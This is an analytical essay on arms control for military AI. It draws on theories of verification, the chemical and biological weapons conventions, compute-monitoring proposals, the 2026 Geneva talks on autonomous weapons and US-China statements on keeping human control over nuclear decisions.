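To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They started from existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Because some technologies changed so much over time, Vaynman and Volpe treated different periods separately, which gave them 29 episodes. They used a fixed set of questions to rate each episode high or low on each of the two properties. They then looked at whether states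 had tried to negotiate limits, and whether the negotiators had worried about detecting violations or about revealing secrets.

These ratings require judgment about which questions matter most, since the answers can point in different directions. The episodes are also unevenly spread. Sixteen involve technologies that are easy to distinguish and widely used, six involve technologies that are hard to distinguish but niche, five fall in the dead zone, and only two fall in the category with the best prospects.

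Rockets provide the most convincing evidence because military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open launch pads. American intelligence could now tell the two apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

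Weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from civilian spacecraft. In the 1960s the United States was confident that it could recognise a weapon in orbit, and states banned nuclear weapons there without inspections. Later spacecraft that could approach other satellites to repair them could also damage them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon.

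Politics also changed during these years, so neither story isolates the effect of technology. Vaynman and Volpe accept this and claim only that technology has an influence of its own. Vaynman's later work concentrates on politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Wasil and colleagues expect that how much transparency governments accept for AI will depend on how dangerous they think it is, a judgment that may also change faster than the technology.

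### Why chemistry and biology ended up apart

Vaynman and Volpe treat chemistry since 1850 as one episode. They rate its military and civilian uses as hard to distinguish because the nerve agent sarin is a clear liquid, like the common industrial chemical ethylene glycol, and because multipurpose plants can switch quickly from civilian products to weapons. They rate its civilian integration as high, since nearly every industry buys chemicals, but its military integration as low, because armies left poison gas to specialist units with a few narrow tasks.

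Biotechnology since the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 gets the same ratings. Genetic engineering has spread through medicine and farming, but armies kept germ weapons in isolated programmes.

Since the theory gives no single prediction for this mixture, Vaynman and Volpe looked at whose secrets mattered more in the negotiations. They found that the armed forces saw few risks in chemical inspections. Chemical companies objected at first but eventually agreed, partly because their governments already inspected them and partly because competitors had little left to learn about a mature technology. Vaynman and Volpe therefore group chemistry with niche technologies such as nuclear power. They place biotechnology in the dead zone because its companies had valuable new discoveries to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

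Vaynman and Volpe cannot distinguish biology from chemistry by their ratings alone, so they rely on how governments and companies behaved in the talks. This weakens the theory, because that behavior is part of what they set out to explain. Nobody could have used the theory to predict that the Chemical Weapons Convention would get inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention wouldn't.

The BWC is the only treaty that Vaynman and Volpe find in the dead zone. They say it gives their theory "moderate" support, since the treaty has no means of verification and the Soviet Union broke it largely undetected. They attribute the treaty partly to the American belief that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. They suggest that having no treaty might have been better, but this overlooks that the BWC made it much harder for Moscow to defend its programme once outsiders knew about it.

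A simpler explanation is that Vaynman and Volpe start the period too early. By their own account, biotechnology spread widely because of genetic engineering techniques that arrived in 1973, a year after the BWC opened for signature. If the period began then, the dead zone would contain only the failed attempts to add inspections to the BWC. The treaty itself would belong with the niche technologies, where treaties are possible, although Vaynman and Volpe don't predict a complete ban without inspectors there either.

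### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, because any sign of their purpose would be inside the software. Inspectors would therefore need access to a system's inner workings. But armed forces and companies are also adopting AI for many other purposes, so a government that opened one system to inspectors might reveal how others worked. AI would then fall in the dead zone, because it would be both highly integrated and hard to distinguish as military or civilian. They write that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

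Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, because other states can often see the effects of an action without inspecting anything. The Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not stockpiles of them, and Vaynman and Volpe treat it as a case in which a narrow rule overcame the problem of detection. The main drawback, as they admit, is that other states can respond only after the harm is done.

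The use of AI in an attack is also harder to detect than the use of a nerve agent. Doctors can recognise a nerve agent's effects, but nobody can tell from a bomb crater whether an officer or a program chose the target. Rules on behaviour would work best for acts that are visible whether a person or a program chose them, such as an attack on a hospital, but the laws of war already cover many such acts.

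### An extrapolation

Vaynman and Volpe's sample contains only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them. They left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and components such as semiconductors. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast about AI extends the theory to a kind of technology on which they did not test it.

Vaynman and Volpe had a sensible reason for leaving out enabling technologies such as electricity and engines. They quickly rated 12 of these technologies, and ten came out as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish. No treaty limits any of the 12, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. They thought this would be misleading, because governments had little interest in limiting such technologies. The same reasoning weakens any forecast about AI that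 relies on enabling technologies, because the lack of a treaty that no government wanted doesn't show that a treaty would fail where governments did want one.

The forecast also depends on how broadly one defines a technology. Armies use chemicals in explosives, fuels and advanced materials. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this, but they rate the military integration of chemical weapons alone, so chemistry appears to have only a niche military role. If they had rated all military uses of chemicals, as they do for AI, chemistry would probably be in the dead zone too, and the CWC would be an exception to the forecast. A treaty on weaponized AI would cover some uses of AI, much as the CWC covers some uses of chemicals.

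But a narrower definition might not change the result. The closest comparison in Vaynman and Volpe's sample is cyber weapons, which they separate from the rest of information technology in the same way. These still fall in the dead zone, and no arms control treaty limits them. Gas was also physically separate from an army's other work, whereas a model that selects targets may run on the same computers as one that schedules repairs. They are probably right that AI will be harder to control than chemistry, but their evidence doesn't justify the word "insurmountable".

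### What a large training run gives away

Some researchers propose monitoring compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI systems, instead of inspecting software. Developers train a model by having it process huge amounts of data, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for this work, draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them need up to seven megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment. That requires a substantial building and power supply. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls a training run of this size "a reasonably visible industrial event" in his article *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

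The size of the smallest hidden chip cluster that outsiders could detect is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification proposals, puts it at about 10,000 H100s or equivalent, but notes that this figure comes from a single analysis. It also warns that nobody knows how much a government could hide if it tried, and that legal and commercial objections might stop a verification scheme before technical limits did.

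A satellite may show that a country is operating a huge data centre but not whether its customers are civilian or military, so the data centre can be visible without being distinguishable in Vaynman and Volpe's sense. A rule based on the size of a training run avoids this problem by treating civilian and military runs alike. It resembles the choice in Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example to watch a few large plants instead of every base. The BWC and the CWC, by contrast, judge by purpose.

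### How the checks would work

Suppose two governments agree that developers must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion elementary calculations. A company has a cluster of 40,000 chips, each of which completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The cluster performs about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a training run using all of it would pass the threshold after about 72 days.

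The company trains a model for 100 days, which takes about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. It tells inspectors that it trained for only 60 days, which would take about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. It says the chips spent the other 40 days answering customers' questions.

The simplest check compares the company's declaration with other records. Sales documents and an inventory would show that the company has 40,000 chips, and electricity bills would show that they ran for 100 days. Inspectors would then know that the cluster could have crossed the threshold, but not whether it did.

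Cryptographic attestation could settle the question. A chip attests to its work by signing a record with a key that only it holds, so inspectors can detect a forged or altered record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to each chip. When the chip produces an intermediate result, the processor attaches a signed receipt stating how much computing went into it. The next chip adds its own work to the count and passes on a new receipt. Inspectors could trace the receipts for the finished model back to the random numbers its training started from and add up the computing, counting shared work only once. Here the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁶, which would contradict the company's account.

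The company might instead show inspectors an unfinished version of the model from day 60, with valid receipts for those 60 days. It would still have to account for what 40,000 chips did for another 40 days. A complete system therefore has to cover all the chips' work, not just the model the company chooses to present.

The weakest point is the hardware. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers who share their machines, but those customers don't expect a government to take the chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes processors that would erase their secrets if someone broke into them. According to the paper, the gap between the commercial systems and ones that could resist a state is "substantial but is narrowing". Chips without such processors, including any that a government had hidden, would produce no receipts.

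### Looking for hidden training

Other methods try to detect training from outside the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal training hidden among ordinary work such as answering customers' questions. Chips that train a model together work in repeated steps, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. A program that searched for this rhythm usually detected long runs within a day, even when the operator had tried to disguise them. The method might miss a developer who found an efficient way to train without the chips working in step.

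*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current a chip draws. The measurements came from Nvidia's H200, so they do not show how well the method would work across a data centre with many types of chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, and the time each piece passed. Each fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code calculated from the data that doesn't reveal the data itself. If inspectors later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that its declared work produced the same fingerprints. The device wouldn't require a processor that both governments trust.

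Inspectors could also try to rule out large training runs instead of measuring them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips need fast connections to train a large model together but can answer users' questions with slower ones. The paper finds the idea promising but lists many drawbacks. Developers are getting better at spreading a run across distant sites, so inspectors might not be able to ignore data centres with only a few hundred chips. Several of the paper's methods suit only the way developers train large language models today.

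*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips over several months. This protects universities and small companies from inspection, but it also means that a government could run any project below that size without being checked.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley accepts that large training runs are visible, but doubts that this solves the problem. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any run above a certain size, and a joint technical body would compare their records. The agreement would aim to prevent surprise without limiting what either side could build. Daley thinks the two governments would want it only if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent.

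The records that prove compliance would also contain military and commercial intelligence. Inspectors who measured chip use over months might learn how often a laboratory ran experiments, how reliable its equipment was, and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. A rival government could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and AI would make such analysis easier. The rival could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better software, so a state has to consider what they might reveal in the future as well as today.

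This is the transparency-security trade-off, further complicated because the software that finds violations also finds secrets. Daley argues that the problem reinforces itself. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves the other side less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the agreement cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Improvements in AI could speed up this cycle by making monitoring more revealing and cheating easier.

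Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In Daley's view, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

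Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. Designers should build monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability". Governments should also agree in advance on how to test claims that someone could evade the rules, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close.

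Arms inspectors already use simpler ways to limit what they learn. The OPCW's instruments, for example, display only chemicals in its library. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors under START I, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear forces, stayed at some sites around the clock but searched only vehicles and containers large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. AI is harder to inspect this way because much of the information about compliance, such as how many chips a country is using and for how long, is itself strategically valuable. A cryptographic proof might one day show that a computing run stayed below a threshold without revealing its exact size. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks but doubts it shows that a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

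His argument is strongest against the hope that better technology alone will solve the problem. It is less certain that the cycle would usually end in failure. No two states have yet run such a system for AI, and a government that feared surprise enough might accept some leaks. In 1987 the superpowers accepted highly intrusive inspections to check the destruction of their intermediate-range missiles, though their treaty ended the inspections after a fixed period, which limited how much each side could learn.

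### A run's size and a model's use

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, inspectors would know how much compute went into a model but little about whether anyone had turned it into a weapon. The general purpose criterion covers purpose, type and quantity, and compute measures only quantity. A drug company and an air force might each train a model of the same size, or both use the same one.

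Records of training data could provide some evidence of a model's type. They could include fingerprints of the data, so that a developer could later prove to inspectors which data it had used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a developer might also be able to prove that it had not used particular kinds of data. If a model had trained on thousands of hours of missile guidance records, inspectors would have reason to question its owner. But a general-purpose model learns from a broad mixture of text, images and software, much of it useful for both military and civilian purposes.

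An army can also adapt a finished model for military work. Further training on a small, specialised dataset usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, far below any threshold set for the largest training runs. The army may not need to retrain the model at all if it can connect the model to maps, sensors and weapons and give it instructions. Other military systems, such as the image recognition software in a small drone, may be so small that inspectors would not notice any stage of their development.

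Chemical inspectors can at least compare what a plant bought with what it sold. A trained model, however, is a computer file that its owner can copy for a defence ministry while still serving civilian customers, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

Researchers in this field generally recognise the limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly sets aside the question of which work a treaty should allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes military limits among the rules its methods might help to check, but leaves much of the work of turning such limits into technical rules for later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND study that recommends combining chip monitoring with customer checks.

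Checks on customers might work for a company that rents out computing power or sells access to a model over the internet, because it can ask who its customers are and sometimes see what they are doing. These checks would not cover an army that runs its own copy of a model on its own computers. To find out whether that copy helps choose targets, inspectors would have to examine the army's command systems, the systems it would least want a rival to see.

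## Could a ban on weaponized AI be written on the same model?

Even inspectors with access to an army's command systems would need to know what counts as a violation. The BWC and the CWC define violations with the general purpose criterion, which judges an agent or chemical by its purpose, type and quantity. Substituting "AI systems" into the treaties' definitions is one way to test how much of that rule would work for software.

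### Rewriting the definitions

Article I of the BWC, with AI systems in place of germs and toxins, would read roughly like this:

> Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire or keep AI systems of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, nor weapons or equipment designed to use such systems for hostile purposes.

The conventions' limit on quantity would have almost no effect on AI. Iraq's 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin were incriminating because no hospital could use that much. The owner of a general-purpose model can copy it at almost no cost, and the number of copies running depends on how many people are using it, so a shopping website might run thousands while an air force runs a few dozen. Counting chips wouldn't help, because civilian companies also own enormous numbers of them.

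The limit on type does little more. Anthrax dried into particles small enough to inhale is hard to justify for peaceful purposes, but a general-purpose model has many peaceful uses by definition. Even a specialised program can easily be turned to designing weapons. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery program that proposed 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours after researchers made it look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. A limit on type would exclude a few systems, such as an image recogniser trained only to spot tanks from the air, but not the general models used for most tasks.

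The remaining test is the owner's intention. The BWC requires holders of biological agents to have a peaceful justification, but an army with a general-purpose model can always give one, such as translating documents, and it will usually be true.

The draft also regulates what a state keeps, which suits chemicals better than software. A cylinder of chlorine goes either to a waterworks or into a bomb, but one copy of a model can plan both a vaccination campaign and an air raid. If that copy counts as a weapon, the army must delete software it also uses lawfully, and if it doesn't, the army may keep software it also uses unlawfully.

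The word "peaceful" causes a different problem. Space lawyers have argued for decades about whether it excludes all military activity or only aggression, and on the stricter reading an army could not use AI to order boots. The CWC is a better starting point because it expressly permits military purposes that don't depend on toxicity. But a drafter then needs an equivalent of toxicity, the property through which a chemical weapon does harm. A model produces only text, numbers or commands, and something else does the damage. The closest equivalent is probably the choice of target, which gives this draft:

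> "AI weapon" means any AI system, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include military ones that do not depend on the system choosing whom or what to attack.

### Five jobs for one model

Suppose an army runs a general-purpose model on its own computers and first uses it for logistics, such as working out which trucks should carry fuel and when to order spare parts. The CWC-style draft clearly permits this. Logistics helps an army fight, but so does clean drinking water, and the CWC lets armies disinfect water with chlorine.

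The army then has the model summarise intercepted radio messages. The draft permits this too, because a summary doesn't choose anyone to attack, but the distinction is harder to maintain here. If the model reduces 10,000 messages to two pages and mentions that an enemy commander sleeps at a certain farmhouse, it has done much of the targeting. Another officer might use the same two pages to warn a town or check that a ceasefire is holding. The purpose of a summary may therefore depend on who reads it, whereas a laboratory that grows anthrax to test masks knows its purpose beforehand. An army that wanted to evade the ban could also ask for target lists and call them summaries.

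When a model is openly used to choose targets, whether the ban applies depends on what counts as choosing. If a model ranks buildings for an air strike and an officer's approval of each one is enough to make this lawful, the ban may achieve very little. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

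A stricter rule that counted recommendations as choices would cover too much. Israel's Iron Dome defence system calculates which incoming rockets will land in populated areas and lets the others fall. That is a choice of what to attack, and few governments would give up such a system. An exemption modelled on the CWC's allowance for protection against chemical weapons wouldn't cover it, because the exemption would apply only to defence against AI weapons. The draft would need to specify how much of the choosing a person must do, and neither convention contains a clause that could serve as a model.

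The army next asks the model to find flaws in software. The draft permits this because the model isn't choosing a target, even though an attacker could use a flaw to shut down a power station. A drafter could add breaking into computers to the prohibited purposes, but would then have to exempt security companies, which look for flaws in order to fix them. The problem is much like the one with biodefence, because an army can say it needs to find flaws to protect its own systems, and the same list of flaws would guide an attack.

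The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. After someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, hackers used the flaw in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A rule requiring governments to report flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time would be clearer than one based on purpose, because the maker would know whether a report had arrived. Intelligence agencies, which use such flaws for spying, would strongly resist it.

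Finally, the army connects the model to an armed drone and lets it fire without human approval. This is the clearest case under the draft, because the system alone chooses whom to attack. But the ban still covers the wrong set of weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI. Israel's Harpy drone, designed decades ago, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. A government could claim that its own weapon followed similarly simple rules and contained no AI, and there is no agreed test for what counts as AI.

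The paragraph on hardware wouldn't settle the matter either. The drone might be a commercial model and the AI an office product. The Ploughshares Monitor notes that civilian developers know their products could have military uses but don't design them for those uses. Only the short program that connects the two would be "designed" for an attack, so a treaty would have to cover the combination.

### Can anyone define an AI weapon?

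Some people who have compared AI with biology think a complete ban like the BWC's is implausible because nobody can say exactly what an "AI weapon" is. Others reply that a system designed to find and destroy targets on its own is plainly a weapon, and is no harder to tell apart from civilian software than a germ weapon is from civilian biology.

The comparison with biology is fair up to a point. The BWC, too, is clear only in extreme cases, and a drone that hunts people by itself is one. Vagueness in borderline cases isn't a good enough reason to go without a definition.

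But the sceptics are talking about a complete ban, and on that they have the stronger case. The BWC covers every hostile use of germs, including germs that don't exist yet, while a ban on autonomous targeting would cover only one hostile use of AI. A state could obey it and still use a model to propose every target and find flaws in an enemy's power grid, as long as a person gave the final order.

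Some who think AI weapons can be defined go further and suggest that governments may come to see artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself as a weapons technology and ban its development. That might avoid arguments about purpose, but it would also stop people from building AGI for medicine. Both conventions depend on a compromise that allows such peaceful uses, so supporters of a ban would need a justification other than these two treaties.

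A treaty could instead prohibit a finished weapon, as states did with blinding lasers in 1995. Lasers, like AI, have many uses, including surgery and measuring distances on a battlefield. The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and exempts incidental blinding from other lawful military uses, so states did not have to define a peaceful laser. It helped that a blinding laser was a separate device with a distinctive effect, and that hardly any army depended on one. An autonomous drone, by contrast, may look the same as a remotely piloted one and cause the same damage.

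A treaty could also prohibit a function, whatever machine performs it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes this approach. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published by the ICRC, describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This description would cover both the Harpy and a drone with the latest model on board. It would not cover the first four of the army's five jobs, as long as a person decides on each attack. But if a menu setting determines whether a drone needs approval to attack, a ban on owning autonomous weapons would be nearly impossible to apply, and a ban on using drones without approval would be easier to write than to verify.

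### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons causing excessive suffering or striking indiscriminately and includes the protocol on blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", which could be anything from a political declaration to a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and the group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

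The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the full text. The definition does not mention AI. States as opposed as Russia and Austria accepted this wording after years in which people called the subject undefinable.

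The wording changed repeatedly. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates discussed an ICRC suggestion in September 2025 on how to describe a weapon's critical functions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair presented further changes to the draft in January 2026. Each function on the list makes the definition narrower. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to be covered, a government can argue that a weapon falls outside the definition because a person identified the target.

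An earlier draft addressed one version of that argument. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2025) specified that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if a person sets the parameters for its targets, for example by telling it to attack any tank in a certain valley, or can use it without killing, such as to destroy equipment. The definition adopted in September refers to loss of life.

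Sari thinks the final wording may also be too broad. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", so a component counted only if the weapon needed it. His example of a part that wouldn't count is a military weather station, which helps a missile battery but isn't needed for firing. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair said it meant the same and avoided a term that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the units may change from one attack to the next, so it wouldn't always be possible to say in advance which combination was the weapon.

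The word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, it could cover a component just because it can contribute to an attack. On that reading, the model that summarises intercepted messages might become part of a weapon system as soon as an autonomous drone could use its summaries. The model's owner might then have to review it for legality, as a 1977 treaty on the laws of war requires for new weapons. Sari doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw, but he points out that nobody knows whether the experts intended it. They may have replaced the problem of defining a weapon with the problem of deciding what counts as a "combination".

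The report also affirms that obeying the laws of war requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Governments interpret this requirement differently. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control created no new legal standard and didn't mean constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. At a later meeting, Russia argued that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States also wanted flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

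Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists further cuts that Russia and the United States obtained in the last days. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable, and it refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law. It also drops references to design and development, the cut that takes the text furthest from the BWC and closest to the Geneva Protocol, which restricted the use of weapons but not their development.

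Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to stress what the text lost. Austria, which also wants a treaty, made a similar complaint at the later meeting. Its delegate said a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiation.

### What the November conference decided

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of its members can't open negotiations by itself.

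The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used "develop", according to *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

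Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres, however, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that procedural disputes stopped the conference from reviewing how members apply the existing convention.

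Russia's main argument against new rules is that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They do, and commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon they use. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A system that doesn't panic might do so in some conditions, but the claim is hard to assess without evidence of how particular weapons perform, which the laws of war don't oblige governments to publish.

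The other side argues that existing law assumes someone knows what a weapon will strike. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will attack, or when and where. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the experts' last session, therefore proposes banning autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A school with troops inside can be a lawful target, but only because of how the enemy is using it, and the proposal would leave that judgment to people. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

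Neither the September text nor the ICRC's proposal would cover most of what an army could do with a general-purpose model.

| Use of the model | September 2026 definition | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planning logistics | Outside | Outside |
| Summarising intercepted messages | Outside, unless it counts as part of a weapon that uses the summaries | Outside |
| Choosing targets that a person approves | Outside, if the approval counts as intervention | Outside, on the same condition |
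| Finding software flaws | Outside | Outside |
| Firing without human approval | Inside, so the rules on control apply | Banned if it targets people or is unpredictable, otherwise restricted |

The gaps are partly deliberate. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and if negotiators had tried to include spying and hacking, they probably still wouldn't have agreed on a definition. The most serious omission is AI that chooses targets for a person to approve, because armies can use it on a large scale and still truthfully say that a human made each decision.

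### Lessons from other security treaties

Wasil and colleagues studied how existing agreements on dual-use technology work once states have made them, rather than what an AI agreement should forbid. Besides the two conventions, they examined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each one, they described its purpose, powers and governance, and a case in which a member had broken or undermined it.

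The lesson about adapting to new technology bears most directly on drafting. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement update its two lists of controlled goods by consensus. Russia has obstructed updates since invading Ukraine in 2022, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Other governments have set up their own controls outside it. A treaty that listed forbidden kinds of AI could get stuck in the same way, and much sooner, because the list would need changing more often.

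The CWC avoids some of this because its ban doesn't depend on its lists of chemicals, which its members left unchanged until 2019. Wasil and colleagues recommend that an AI institution employ technical experts who can follow developments and interpret tests of new models. Such experts could help keep a list of dangerous functions up to date, though governments would still decide what went on it.

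The case studies also show how treaties accommodate the most capable states. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW's council reserves places in each region for the countries with the largest chemical industries. Wasil and colleagues expect that an AI body would similarly have to give extra weight to the United States and China. In the Geneva talks, the United States already has a veto, but so does every other member, so the veto doesn't give powerful states extra weight.

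They found that the IAEA and the OPCW depend on others for enforcement. Both can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council can compel a state to act, and Russian vetoes there protected Syria. The agencies can also learn of violations from outsiders, as in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. After inspections confirmed a breach, sanctions and years of talks led to the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme. The United States left it in 2018 even though inspectors had verified Iran's compliance.

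These lessons are sensible but come from a small and favourable sample. Wasil and colleagues chose agreements that states had concluded, so the cases can't show why states never reached agreements on other technologies. The paper is most useful for designing an institution once governments have agreed on a rule, but they haven't agreed on one for AI weapons.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

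Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty between the United States and China could avoid the deadlock that consensus produces in larger groups. They also warn that agreements between two countries are vulnerable to a crisis between them, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account. China's government published the same point. Neither leader had to define an AI weapon, or even AI, because the statement concerns who makes the decision and would apply equally to a simple automatic trigger. Both governments also had selfish reasons to agree, since no leader wants a machine on either side to start a nuclear war.

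The Lima statement is a political commitment with no inspections or means of enforcement. It is also narrower than a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. That promise covers the warnings and analysis a president relies on, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself.

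In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Under the wording agreed in Lima, a government could have a program judge such alarms, as long as a person still decided whether to launch.

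## Would states and scientists keep such a rule?

If states promised that no AI system would choose whom or what to attack unless a person decided on each attack, inspectors could seldom check whether they kept that promise. The rule would therefore hold only if governments had other reasons to keep it.

The BWC has been in that position since 1975. Many armies saw little use for germ weapons, and the strongest had nuclear weapons instead. The public found germ weapons repellent, factories needed months to start making them, and few governments had the skill to make them. A rule for AI would lack most of these advantages, though the evidence is firmer for some than for others.

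### What armies want from AI

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the US armed forces. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes him crediting "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" with the spread of cheap precision weapons. According to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026), the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the previous year's $226 million. Congress has to approve the money, and some of it may have come from other parts of the budget. The command is about a year away, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

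China publishes no comparable figure. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 its army showed off uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

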